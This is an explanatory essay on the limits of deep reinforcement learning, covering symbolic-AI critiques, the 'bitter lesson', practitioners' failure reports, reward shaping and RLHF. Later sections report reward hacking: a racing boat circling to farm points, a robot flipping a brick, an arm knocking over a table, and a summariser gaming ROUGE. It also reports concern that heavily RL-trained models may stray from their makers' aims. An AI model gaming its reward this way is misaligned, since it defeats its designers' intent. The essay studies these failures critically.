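| Good bricks on one side, bad bricks on the other | −3.80 | 1.55 | 5.77 |

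The Schema Network averaged 36.33 on standard Breakout, and raising the paddle or adding a wall barely lowered its score. In the first four tests, its averages included all five training runs, while A3C's included only the best two of five, which favoured A3C.

Vicarious's program had a big advantage because it didn't have to recognise objects in raw images, which is a large part of what deep learning is for. Kansky and colleagues assumed that some vision system would find and track the objects, and supplied a list that labelled every pixel of every object with the part it belonged to. Anticipating an objection, they also gave one version of A3C equivalent information, as 34 extra layers on top of the image. This helped A3C a good deal with the raised paddle and the three balls but not at all with the wall or the moving bricks, so the labels alone don't explain the difference between the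 two systems.

The symbolic program's advantage is hard to explain because the two programs differed in more than their use of symbols. The symbolic program planned with a model of the game, while the other had learned a policy for a single layout. Raising the paddle changes the best policy but not the way a ball bounces, so any planner with an accurate model should still play well, whether the model consists of rules or of network weights. A fair test of symbols would also include a neural network that learned to predict the game and planned with its predictions.

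The published results also give no score for A3C on standard Breakout, so they don't show how well it had learned the game or how far its score fell when the layout changed. Vicarious's test world was unusually tidy, since nothing in it happened by chance and the program observed every object perfectly. Even so, the researchers had to remove contradictory examples before training. Marcus, who relied heavily on the experiment, admitted in a footnote that Schema Networks apparently lacked the generality of DeepMind's method, which had learned dozens of games.

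### What DeepMind built into AlphaZero

AlphaZero was awkward for the symbolic critics because it seemed to have reached the top of three games from nothing. DeepMind had written that its immediate predecessor, AlphaGo Zero, started "*tabula rasa*", as a blank slate. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, disputed this with a simple scheme:

$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

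Here $a$ stands for the algorithms a system starts with, $r$ for its built-in ways of representing things, $k$ for its built-in knowledge, and $e$ for experience. A true blank slate would have no $r$ or $k$ and a minimal $a$, perhaps just a rule for adjusting weights after a reward.

DeepMind's programs had much more than that. The engineers wrote the tree search themselves and gave each program the rules and the shape of the board. They used *convolution*, a network design that applies the same pattern detector at every position, so a pattern learned in one corner of the board is recognisable in another. AlphaGo Zero also had a procedure that used Go's symmetry, since rotating or reflecting a position doesn't change its value. DeepMind left this procedure out for chess, which lacks that symmetry, and Marcus pointed out that somebody had to know enough about both games to make that choice.

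The older Atari agent, which was not given the rules and did not use tree search, was closer to a blank slate than AlphaZero. Marcus inferred that the extra structure explained part of AlphaZero's superiority. He suspected that DeepMind had tried the Atari method on Go, failed, and not reported it, but he had no evidence.

He was right that "blank slate" was an exaggeration, but some of the built-in structure turned out to be unnecessary. In November 2019 DeepMind announced MuZero, which still had a built-in tree search but learned its own model of each game to search with instead of using the rules. It matched AlphaZero on all three board games and also played Atari.

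Marcus wanted AI systems to have much more built in than tree search. In a debate at NYU in October 2017, he had proposed ten starting points for AI, including representations of objects, operations over variables, causality, and the difference between a kind of thing and an individual of that kind. LeCun answered that none of the ten needed to be innate. Marcus thought this odd from the inventor of convolutional networks, who had written in 1989 that generalisation improves with the amount of built-in knowledge. But Marcus admitted that his case for innate knowledge was weaker than his criticism of DeepMind, because nobody had systematically tested which kinds of built-in knowledge help across many different problems.

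### The bitter lesson and a reply

The most influential answer to this line of thought is *The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), an essay of about a page that draws on 70 years of AI research and doesn't mention Marcus. Richard Sutton is one of the founders of modern RL and later co-authored "Reward Is Enough".

In "The Bitter Lesson" (2019), Rich Sutton argued that researchers keep building their own understanding of a problem into their programs. This helps at first and satisfies the researchers, but progress then levels off. As computing gets cheaper, a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes theirs. He cited chess, where the program that beat the world champion in 1997 relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Go followed the same course 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs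 that contained knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and deep learning then relied on human knowledge even less.

Sutton concluded that search and learning seem to be the only kinds of method that improve without limit as computing grows. He told researchers to stop building in simple ideas about "space, objects, multiple agents, or symmetries", which overlap heavily with Marcus's list. He argued that programmers should instead supply methods that let the machine discover such things itself.

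Sutton and Marcus could both cite AlphaZero as support. Marcus counted its tree search as built-in symbolic machinery, while Sutton counted search as one of the two general methods, along with learning. They agreed that programmers have to supply something, but disagreed about whether it should include particular facts about the world. AlphaZero is weak evidence on that question because it only played board games.

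The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within a week with *A Better Lesson*, which argued that deep learning still relied on human ingenuity, now applied to designing networks and preparing training data. Convolution was again the main example. Brooks thought it absurd to make a network learn from scratch that an object can appear anywhere in a picture, and expected this to take far more computation. He also described a network that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a speed limit sign. People don't make that mistake, he said, because they know stop signs are red, and their vision corrects for changes in lighting in a way nobody had built into the network.

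His other objections were about resources. Only big companies had the budgets for large networks, and chips were no longer improving as fast as they once had. A self-driving car needed about 2,500 watts for its computing, whereas a human brain runs on about 20. He wanted researchers to count all the resources a method uses, including the human work hidden in it.

Brooks was right that the work had moved, but this doesn't refute Sutton, who claimed only that general methods win in the end, not that they are cheap or need no engineers. On convolution, the later evidence favours Sutton. In 2020 Google researchers introduced the Vision Transformer, an image classifier that largely did without convolution. It did worse than convolutional networks when trained on about a million images, but better when trained on 300 million. The knowledge built into convolution helped when data was scarce and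 became unnecessary when there was enough data to learn it from. That doesn't help a robot that can't collect 300 million examples, which is roughly Brooks's point about cost.

### Language models that use tools

Language models can now handle several of the examples Marcus used against deep learning in 2018. A current model can apply his definition of the invented word "schmister" and recognize that a polyester shirt can't be made into a salad, without built-in symbols for sisters or shirts. This makes it hard to maintain the strong form of the symbolic claim, that a network can't do such things unless its designers build in variables and concepts.

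But the strongest systems supplement neural networks by writing and running programs, searching through alternatives, and sending proofs to software that checks every step. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI*, Marcus (2025) claimed two leading models, from OpenAI and xAI, as evidence for his side, along with DeepMind's mathematical systems. One of the DeepMind systems, AlphaGeometry, pairs a language model that suggests new lines and points for a diagram with a symbolic program that works out what follows. Scientific American also presented it as a good example of neurosymbolic AI, but added that nobody yet knows how best to combine the two approaches in an all-purpose system.

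In April 2026 Marcus made a bolder claim about Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with a language model. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, he described a central part of its code as a big set of if-then rules with 486 branch points, nested 12 levels deep, which he considered classical symbolic AI. In a post on X that May, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code, and said the product was no victory for pure language models.

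These counts don't establish much. Nearly all ordinary software consists of if-then rules, so on this definition almost any product with a neural network in it is neurosymbolic. It matters more which part supplies the ability. The if-then rules can control when a tool runs and how its output is used, but the language model has to interpret the request and write the code. Marcus can fairly say that he hasn't changed his position, since in 2018 he already called deep learning "one tool among many". But in the same month he also asked for innate objects, variables and causality, and a code interpreter is a separate program that a network has learned to use, not any of those.

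Marcus has better evidence from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. A short rule solves it for any number of disks. In 2025 Apple researchers found that reasoning models solved small versions but broke down on larger ones, and Marcus returned to this result in *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* as support for his view. The test resembles his 1997 experiment, since the rule stays the same and only the size of the problem goes beyond what the network can manage. The comparison is imperfect because solving the puzzle with $n$ disks takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves, or 1,023 for ten disks, and somebody who knew the rule could still slip while writing them out. A model that writes a five-line program for the puzzle has the rule in the form Marcus asked for, even if it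 can't carry it out unaided.

Sutton's supporters can describe the proof checker in the same systems as part of the environment, like the rules of chess. The programmers supply the checker but not the mathematical ideas, and the network learns by trial and error to produce proofs that the checker accepts.

One way to test the two readings is to remove the symbolic tools. If they are essential, a model's performance on hard reasoning should collapse without them, and larger models shouldn't close the gap. Mathematics has provided a partial test. In 2024 DeepMind reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad with AlphaProof and a new version of AlphaGeometry, both of which relied on formal symbolic systems. In July 2025 OpenAI and DeepMind each reported a gold-medal score from a language model that wrote its proofs in ordinary language, without a proof checker. The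 2025 results count against Marcus on problems of this length. Tools may remain necessary for very long calculations and large programs, where a single error ruins the result, as they are for people.

Researchers could also compare systems with built-in concepts, such as objects and causes, to systems with only general tools, while increasing the data and computing power given to both. If Sutton is right, the built-in concepts will help at first and then stop helping, as happened with convolution. Marcus should expect the advantage to last, especially when the layout changes after training. Researchers would need to account for what designers put in through the training data as well, because text from most of the internet already covers Breakout, the Tower of Hanoi and probably the schmister.

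## Practitioners' reports of what went wrong

Some people who used deep RL every day were as blunt about it as Marcus, who criticised it as an outsider. Their complaint was more practical than his. They found that deep RL usually failed when they tried it on a new problem. The best-known account is Alex Irpan's February 2018 essay "Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet". Irpan was then working on robots at Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories.

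Whenever someone asked Irpan whether RL could solve their problem, he told them it couldn't, and he thought this answer was right at least 70% of the time. He still believed RL could work, and said he wouldn't be working on it otherwise. But he had watched newcomers see a polished demonstration, try the method themselves and underestimate its difficulty every time. Researchers also kept rediscovering the same problems separately, because negative results are hard to turn into a good story.

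### The price in experience

Irpan's first example was Rainbow, a 2017 DeepMind agent that combined several improvements to DQN. Its median score over 57 Atari games reached the human level after about 18 million frames, or 83 hours of play at 60 frames a second. Most people pick up these games in a few minutes, though the comparison is a little harsh because the human level here is a practised player's score, not a beginner's. Still, 18 million frames was good by the field's standards, since the previous record holder had needed 70 million and DeepMind's 2015 agent had not reached the human level in 200 million.

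Simulated robots also needed a lot of training, even though the agent doesn't have to interpret images. The standard tasks took between 100,000 and 10 million steps to learn. In work known as the parkour paper, DeepMind had used 64 "workers" for over 100 hours to train simulated bodies to run and jump over obstacles. Irpan estimated this at 6,400 CPU hours, assuming each worker was one CPU.

He also pointed out that other methods often gave better results. In 2012 researchers had made similar simulated robots move by planning each action in nearly real time, without any training. Ordinary tree search outscored DQN on Atari. Irpan conceded that neither comparison was fair, because the planners could use the simulator itself as a perfect model of their world and model-free RL could not. That unfairness may not matter to an engineer who just wants a robot to walk. He had talked with a few people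 who thought that Boston Dynamics, known for its videos of agile robots, used RL, but its papers at the time described classical control methods.

### The cheetah on its back

In one training run that Irpan showed, HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged body rewarded for speed, ended up travelling on its back. His best guess at how this happened was as follows.

1. While acting at random, the agent found that falling forwards earned more than standing still, so it learned to fall forwards every time.
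2. From there, it found that one big push produced a backflip, which earned slightly more. It learned to do that every time as well.
3. Now it was regularly landing on its back. It could learn to get up and run, or it could learn to wriggle forwards from where it lay, and wriggling was easier.

This is a *local optimum*, a policy that beats every similar policy but is much worse than some very different one. The agent can't easily escape because its training data comes from its own behaviour. Once it flips over in every attempt, it collects almost no experience of being upright. A clumsy first attempt to stand would also slow it down, so training would discourage the steps that lead to running. More random exploration might get it out, but too much fills the data with useless movements. Irpan knew of many proposed exploration methods, some from the 1980s, but none that worked consistently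 in every environment.

He showed another failed run on Reacher, a task in which a two-part arm has to touch a target. The network's random starting weights happened to make it apply nearly full force to the joints, so the arm spun. To stop spinning, the agent would have had to take several unusual actions in a row, and it never did.

The cheetah would have earned more reward by running properly, so the reward itself wasn't at fault. Irpan distinguished such poor local optima from *reward hacking*, in which the agent earns high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. He collected examples of both but thought poor local optima were much more common.

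### Six weeks for one algorithm

When Irpan started at Google Brain, he set out to reproduce a published algorithm and allowed two to three weeks for it. He had some deep RL experience, and the algorithm's first author was an intern in the same laboratory who could answer questions. The work took six weeks because of several software bugs.

The bugs were hard to find because a correct program often fails too. Irpan illustrated this with the simplest robot task in OpenAI's Gym, balancing a pendulum upright. The agent observes three numbers and controls only the turning force, and its reward rises steadily as the pendulum approaches the vertical. After fixing all the bugs, he ran the program ten times, changing only the random seed, and three runs failed. He wrote that if a supervised program did no better than chance 30% of the time, he would be confident that it had a bug, but with RL he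 couldn't tell a bug from a bad setting or bad luck.

Irpan quoted a comment that Andrej Karpathy had posted on Hacker News while at OpenAI. Karpathy had recently spent about six weeks getting a policy-gradient program, written from scratch, to work half the time on a range of problems. He wrote that supervised learning "wants to work" and usually produces something useful even if the programmer makes a mistake, but "RL must be forced to work". He blamed most of the difficulty on how little information the reward gives the network about which actions mattered. Debugging had led him to the same point LeCun made with the cherry, and he thought it explained why better network designs from image recognition made so little difference.

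Matthew Rahtz described the same experience in more detail in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018). As a side project, he rebuilt a system from OpenAI and DeepMind that learns its reward from a person who repeatedly picks the better of two short video clips. He expected the project to take three months, which he thought was pessimistic, but it took about eight, partly because of other things in his life. It cost about $850 in rented computing. Getting the code to work on a supposedly simple task took four times as long as writing it.

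He took a couple of months to discover that the program was scaling the rewards and pixel values wrongly, because the network that predicted the human's choices looked perfectly accurate. When he later corrected a mistake in how that network randomly switched off some of its units during training, the agent stopped learning altogether.

Near the end, Rahtz went back to his easiest task, moving a dot to the centre of a square, and couldn't train an agent to do it. He reran three copies of a job that had worked before, and only one succeeded, which meant his original success had been luck. After that he had to repeat every experiment several times. Testing an idea on the Atari game Pong with three seeds used 480 hours of processor time and cost about $15.

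Reports like these are good evidence of how deep RL fails, but poor evidence of how often it does. Irpan acknowledged that he usually cited papers for their negative examples and left out the positive ones. This was partly justified, since published papers mostly favor successes. But the failures in his essay can't be used to calculate a failure rate, and his figure of 70% was only an impression.

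Even Irpan's pendulum result, the closest he came to a measurement, is very imprecise. Three failures in ten runs are compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, at 95% confidence. Rahtz had also read Irpan's essay and cited it as a sign that his own trouble was normal, so their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems. *Deep Reinforcement Learning That Matters* (Henderson et al., 2018) examined variation between runs more systematically.

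### The case against starting from nothing

Andrey Kurenkov, a graduate student at Stanford, thought these troubles had a common cause. In The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning's foundational flaw* (2018), he asked readers to imagine that they have never played a game of any kind and a friend invites them to play a board game. The friend tells them which moves are allowed, but not what the moves mean or how to win. After weeks of losing and many thousands of games, they barely win one. Kurenkov wrote that anyone in that position would ask what the aim was, but most RL programs have to learn this way, which he called "pure RL".

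He didn't think its successes justified it. To him, Go was "the hardest easy problem", because nothing in it is hidden or random, a computer can simulate it with very little computation, and the only difficulty is the huge number of possible moves. AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, still needed a day and thousands of human lifetimes' worth of play to reach a level that he thought most people would reach almost at once. He thought learning each task from nothing also helped to explain why AI systems were narrow.

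Sutton's warning the following year against building human knowledge into programs doesn't quite answer this. Kurenkov wanted engineers to provide demonstrations, instructions or experience of other tasks, which a network can learn from as data and later improve on, rather than write rules into the network. DeepMind could reply that AlphaGo Zero became stronger than the original AlphaGo, which had started from human games. That shows the human games weren't needed in Go, but not that they did harm, since the two programs differed in other ways. It also has little bearing on tasks where nobody can generate millions of practice games.

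Kurenkov expected the remedy to come mainly from meta-learning, in which a system practises many tasks so that it can learn new ones quickly, and zero-shot learning, in which it does a new task without practising it. People can now explain the rules of an unfamiliar game to a language model in a paragraph, but models gained the ability to use such explanations mostly by learning to predict text, which wasn't among the remedies he listed.

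### Two products, and why there weren't more

Irpan also looked for products that used deep RL and was surprised to find only two, both at Google. One reduced the electricity used by data centres, and the other, AutoML Vision, designed image-recognition networks for customers. Jack Clark of OpenAI had asked about this on Twitter the year before and come to a similar conclusion. Irpan acknowledged that companies in finance or advertising might be keeping quiet about successes, but he thought it more likely that deep RL wasn't robust enough.

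His essay usefully lists what the successes had in common. Deep RL did best when almost unlimited experience was easy to generate, when someone had simplified the problem, when the agent could play against itself, and when the reward was hard to game. If the designers had to shape the reward, frequent rewards helped. Designing neural networks suited deep RL well because the reward was the new network's accuracy, which was what the designers wanted, and even an improvement from 70% to 71% gave the agent useful feedback. RL needed only 12,800 trial designs to produce an excellent one, though each trial required training a network.

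Most real equipment offers few of these advantages. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, of Google Brain and DeepMind, sorted the obstacles into nine groups, with examples that included cooling plants, robots and recommendation systems. Often there is no good simulator, so the agent has to learn on the real system, where its experiments have consequences. It may have to start from old logs produced by another controller. In some systems a single step lasts an hour, and in drug treatment or advertising the result may take months to appear. The agent may not be able to observe a worn motor or a user's state of mind. It may have millions of possible actions, or only milliseconds to choose one. The operators may disagree about what they want, and they will want to know why the system acted as it did.

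Safety changes the mathematical problem. An Atari agent only has to maximise its return, but a controller for a cooling plant must also keep temperatures within limits. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues wrote this as

$$\max_{\pi} R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^k(\pi) \le V_k, \qquad k = 1, \dots, K$$

where $R(\pi)$ is the return of policy $\pi$, $C^k(\pi)$ is the total cost it runs up against the $k$th constraint, and $V_k$ is the most that the operator will tolerate. The formula is simple enough, but the data for it is scarce. A well-run plant hardly ever breaks its limits, so its logs contain few examples of what to avoid, and operators often take a limit so much for granted that they never write it down.

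The list of nine obstacles was expert opinion, but the next year Dulac-Arnold, Levine and colleagues (2020) tested all of them except explainability in *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning*. They took four simulated tasks, from swinging up a pole on a cart to making a humanoid walk, and added problems such as delays and noise. They trained two of the best algorithms available for 30,000 attempts at each task, with five random seeds. Without the added problems, both algorithms matched their best published results. When the researchers combined several of the problems, even mild versions made the agents fail quickly.

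### "Deep RL does work"

Also in 2020, Chen Tessler of the Technion in Israel replied to Irpan in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works*, arguing that research from the previous two years had dealt with most of the problems Irpan raised. He cited algorithms that needed less experience, learned from fixed logs, took their reward from human preferences or escaped bad local optima more easily. He also cited agents that could handle conditions they hadn't encountered in training.

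Tessler explicitly counted deep RL as something that "works" once it stopped failing completely on many seeds while succeeding on others, as it had a few years earlier. He was writing mainly about continuous control, in which an agent sets the forces on a robot's joints, for example. He gave part of the credit to running huge numbers of simulations in parallel, which makes success more reliable but doesn't reduce the amount of experience an agent needs. The agents in the experiments by Dulac-Arnold and colleagues would probably have met his standard on the clean tasks, but they failed as soon as the tasks became less tidy. Irpan had set a much higher standard, wanting something an outsider could take off the shelf and apply to their own problem.

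The rest of Tessler's essay gives Irpan considerable support. The TD3 algorithm had a reputation for failing completely on a simulated humanoid, but Tessler adjusted its settings slightly and got results competitive with the best newer methods. This made him wonder how many published advances came from new ideas and how many from more careful tuning.

He also examined the discount factor $\gamma$, which most researchers set to 0.99 out of habit. It determines roughly how many steps ahead the agent plans:

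$$T_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}$$

The customary discount factor of 0.99 gives an agent an effective horizon of 100 steps. That suited a one-legged hopping robot, for which lower values made the agent too short-sighted to do the task and higher ones made training unstable. A swimming robot needed a longer horizon. Even for robots this simple, practitioners could find the right value only by trial and error.

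### Robots that learned to walk

Four-legged robots are RL's clearest success outside language models. Interconnects' *Pretraining quadrupeds* describes how engineers train a policy by RL in a simulator that varies the conditions widely, then run it on the real robot. Where the physics is too hard to write down, as with the robot's motors, they train a separate network on real measurements and add it to the simulator. Irpan used Boston Dynamics as an example of a company that did without RL, but it has since added RL to the walking controller of Spot, its robot dog.

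This fits the conditions on Irpan's list. Walking is easy to simulate and fairly easy to score, and a robot that has practised on thousands of kinds of virtual ground is less likely to meet real ground unlike any it trained on. Handling objects is harder, partly because simulators are worse at modelling contact and friction. A robotics doctoral student who writes as Elle works on object handling. In *The art of robot reinforcement learning*, written in her third year, she describes RL for robotics as "a constant battle" with odd simulator physics and brittle settings, an experience similar to Rahtz's.

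As with walking, deep RL has made progress on Atari. John Carmack, the game programmer who now works on AI, wrote in his *UpperBound 25 talk notes* that agents reach or pass the top reported human scores on most of the games, given hundreds of millions of frames. Researchers now focus on how quickly an agent can learn. It is harder to tell how much advertising, finance or recommendation systems use deep RL, because companies have the same reasons to keep quiet as they did in 2018.

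### The ways forward that people took

Irpan ended his essay with a list of plausible futures, which has held up better than the essay's title. He suggested using RL only as a fine-tuning step, after a faster method had given the agent a reasonable start, as DeepMind had done with the first AlphaGo. He also suggested learning the reward from human judgements instead of writing it by hand, and cited the OpenAI and DeepMind work that Rahtz was reimplementing. Developers of language models combined both ideas in *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), where a model trained on people's preferences supplies the reward.

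He also hoped for good priors, which are prior knowledge that makes a new task quicker to learn. Like Kurenkov, he was excited about meta-learning as the way to acquire them. He thought deep RL still lacked an equivalent of ImageNet, the huge collection of labelled photographs used to train image recognition networks that anyone could reuse, and he had heard that OpenAI's Universe had been too difficult to fill that role. Pretraining on text later filled it for tasks that can be put into words.

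Another suggestion was that harder training environments might make learning easier, because an agent that faces many variations can't rely on the quirks of one. The builders of walking robots used this approach. Irpan said everyone wanted learned models of the world but few knew how to build them. Such models did well in games with MuZero but have played a smaller part in language models. He also knew people who thought faster computers would solve everything. He expected faster computers to matter a lot but doubted they would be enough.

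Irpan later gave computing power more weight. He has published three sets of forecasts for AGI, which he defines as a system that matches or exceeds people at almost all economically valuable work. The latest is in his January 2024 post *My AI Timelines Have Sped Up (Again)*.

| Chance that AGI exists | Forecast in 2015 | Forecast in 2020 | Forecast in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | by 2045 | by 2035 | by 2028 |
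| 25% | not given | not given | by 2035 |
| 50% | by 2050 | by 2045 | by 2045 |
| 90% | by 2070 | by 2070 | by 2070 |

Irpan's early dates have moved a long way, but his late ones have hardly changed. In 2020 he attributed the change to better tools, more computing power and progress in unsupervised learning. In 2024 he gave more credit to scale and called self-supervised learning the "dark matter" behind every large language model (Irpan, 2024). He still saw a role for RL, but no RL breakthrough had moved his dates.

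By the end of that year he had joined an AI safety team, and his worry about RL had changed. In *late o1 thoughts*, Irpan (2024) discussed OpenAI's o1, a language model trained to reason at length before it answers. He thought RLHF had caused little trouble because developers had only needed to steer models in shallow ways, and because they penalise a model for straying far from what it learned by imitating people. He thought heavier RL might weaken this constraint. He recalled a 2017 Facebook experiment in which two programs learned to bargain in English. When the researchers let them practise against each other for too long, the English turned to gibberish, because the reward depended only on the deal. Users were now reporting stray Chinese and Sanskrit in the summaries of o1's reasoning, and Irpan speculated that RL was pushing the model to pack more thought into fewer words.

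Karpathy has similar misgivings, and The Decoder reports that he calls the reward functions used on language models "super sus". Irpan imagined two equally capable AGI-level systems, one trained mostly by supervised learning with some RL at the end, the other mostly by RL and search. He guessed that the first was 5 to 50 times more likely to share its makers' aims.

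## Rewards that produced the wrong behaviour

The cheetah that wriggled along on its back earned little reward, although its reward was a sensible one. Cases of reward hacking raised a different worry, because the training worked and the agents earned a great deal of reward, but they did so by behaving in ways their designers didn't want.

A sparse reward matches what the designer wants, but the agent may never earn it. Shaping the reward, by also rewarding intermediate steps, makes learning easier, but the agent may find a way to collect those extra rewards without reaching the goal.

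### Stacking two bricks

In *Data-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dexterous Manipulation* (2017), Popov, Heess and colleagues at DeepMind gave a simulated robot arm 7.5 seconds to pick up a Lego Duplo brick and stack it on another. When they gave the agent one point for stacked bricks and nothing otherwise, it learned nothing, because random movements practically never stack two bricks.

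The researchers then added smaller rewards of 0.125 for reaching the brick with the fingers and 0.25 for lifting it 3 centimetres. The agent learned to grasp the brick but got no further. It solved the whole task only when they also added a reward that rose smoothly as the fingers neared the first brick and as the held brick neared the second. Their trained policies stacked the bricks in 95.5% of 1,000 trials.

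Several earlier versions of the reward produced the wrong behaviour. One agent held the brick in a grip that made stacking impossible. Another did not stack because stacking meant losing the grasping reward before gaining the stacking reward. The best-known agent flipped the brick over. Irpan explains that the program measured the brick's position by the height of its bottom face, which rises when the brick tips over.

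Popov and colleagues also found a way to keep the simple reward. They started each attempt partway through the task, in positions taken from a controller that could already do it. A single point for stacking the bricks was then enough, and every training run succeeded within a million steps. But this method first requires a working controller or a human demonstrator.

### Shaping that leaves the best policy alone

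Ng, Harada and Russell had already worked out when extra reward is harmless in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). Klassen's lecture slides on the paper (2016), which have the same title, give an example of extra reward causing a problem. A bicycle loses 1 point per step and gains 100 at the goal. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward now earns 2 points and a step back loses 1, so going forward and then back gains 1 point. With no discounting and no time limit, the bicycle can earn more by repeating this than by reaching the goal.

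Klassen quotes a 1998 report of an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm, who rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards the goal and didn't penalise it for riding away. The cyclist rode in circles of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

The solution is to take the points back when the agent retreats. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$ is the change in potential:

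$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. Over a whole attempt of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t \left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because all the potentials in between cancel. If the final state has a potential of zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, and that depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. The bicycle now gains 3 points going forward and loses 3 going back, so each round trip costs it 2 points in steps. In terms of action values, shaping subtracts the same $\Phi(s)$ from every action available in a state, which leaves their ranking unchanged.

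Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from rescaling the rewards, this is the only kind of change that is safe in every environment. Any other kind can make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment.

Potential-based shaping is only a partial remedy. The theorem guarantees that shaping preserves the best policy under the original reward, so if that reward is wrong, the mistake remains. It doesn't guarantee that the agent will find that policy, and an agent may still get stuck on a poor one, as the cheetah did. The designer also has to find a useful potential. The ideal choice is the true value of each state, but that is what the agent is supposed to learn.

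Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, this shaping has the same effect as starting the agent with better value estimates. According to *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards*, most successful uses of RL in robotics have relied on direct shaping without the guarantee.

### The boat that didn't finish

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a well-known case of reward hacking. OpenAI was testing RL agents internally on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but not directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that agents that scored well would also finish the race.

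The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to arrive just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players. Many people, including Irpan, have since described the boat as collecting power-ups, but OpenAI's account mentions only targets.

DeepMind (2020) attributed the behaviour to shaping that wasn't potential-based. Points based on a potential would have roughly cancelled out over each lap of the lagoon. But the points were the game's own score, which OpenAI had taken as the goal. The theorem on potential-based shaping helps only a designer who already knows which part of the reward is the real goal and which is guidance.

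The post annoyed Irpan at first, because he thought it "blindingly obvious" that a badly specified reward would lead to odd behaviour. When he later looked for a video of the same problem, he found none more compelling than the one in the post. He also passed on three stories from other researchers, warning that they were second-hand and that he had seen no videos. In one, a simulated arm was supposed to reach a point above a table. The program defined the point relative to the table, which nobody had fixed to the floor, so the agent slammed the table until it fell over and the target landed near the arm. Such stories are plausible but add little to the published cases.

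### The summariser with the best score

The published evidence is better for text, because one study included human judgements of the results. *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization* (Paulus, Xiong and Socher, 2017) describes a network trained at Salesforce to summarise news articles. Researchers usually score such summaries with ROUGE, a family of measures that count the words and phrases a summary shares with one written by a person. Ordinary supervised training can't maximise ROUGE directly, but RL can use it as a reward.

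At each training step, the network wrote one summary by sampling words according to its own probabilities, and another by always choosing the most likely word. Training made the sampled summary more probable if it scored higher than the other, and less probable if it scored lower. Five people then rated each model's summaries of 100 articles on a scale from 1 to 10.

| Training | ROUGE-1 | Readability | Relevance |
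|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 38.30 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
| Supervised, then RL on ROUGE | 41.16 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Supervised, then both together | 39.87 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

The model trained on ROUGE alone in its second stage had the highest score and the least readable summaries. Its summary of an article about the racing driver Jenson Button began well but ended in fragments such as "In 11 races." and "And." It still scored 50 on ROUGE-1, while the other two models' summaries of the article scored about 42 and 44. When the researchers used a different version of ROUGE as the reward, the summaries almost always ran to the maximum length and often broke off mid-sentence.

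Combining RL with continued training to predict the words of human summaries gave the best ratings. Paulus and colleagues recommended this combined model, but the score in their abstract, 41.16, came from the model that people found hardest to read. Word prediction kept the combined model's English normal, while the reward pushed it towards better coverage. Developers of language models later used a similar combination.

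### Learning the reward from people

OpenAI proposed three ways to prevent failures like the boat's: learning from human demonstrations, learning from human feedback, and training on many games so that the agent could infer that the goal of a race is to finish. Learning from human feedback had the most influence. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the hand-written reward with a neural network that learned what people wanted. Rahtz later spent eight months rebuilding this system.

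Three processes run at once. The agent acts, and an RL algorithm trains it to maximise the reward that a reward network predicts. The program picks pairs of one- to two-second video clips of the agent's behaviour, and a person chooses the better clip in each pair. The reward network adjusts its predictions to fit all the choices so far.

To connect rewards with choices, the researchers assumed that a person is more likely to prefer the clip with the higher total reward. If $\hat r$ is the predicted reward for an observation $o$ and an action $a$, the predicted probability that a person prefers clip $\sigma^1$ to clip $\sigma^2$ is

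$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

If the clips have predicted totals of 3 and 2, the formula gives the first clip a 73% chance. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings giving the chance that one beats the other. The network learns by minimising the loss

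$$\mathrm{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum \left( \mu(1)\log \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2)\log \hat P[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1] \right)$$

over all the comparisons. Here $\mu(1)$ is 1 if the person chose the first clip, 0 if they chose the second and 0.5 if they called it a tie, and $\mu(2)$ is the remainder. In the example, the loss is 0.31 if the person chooses the first clip and 1.31 if they choose the second, so surprising choices change the network more. The researchers also allowed for a 10% chance that the person answered at random.

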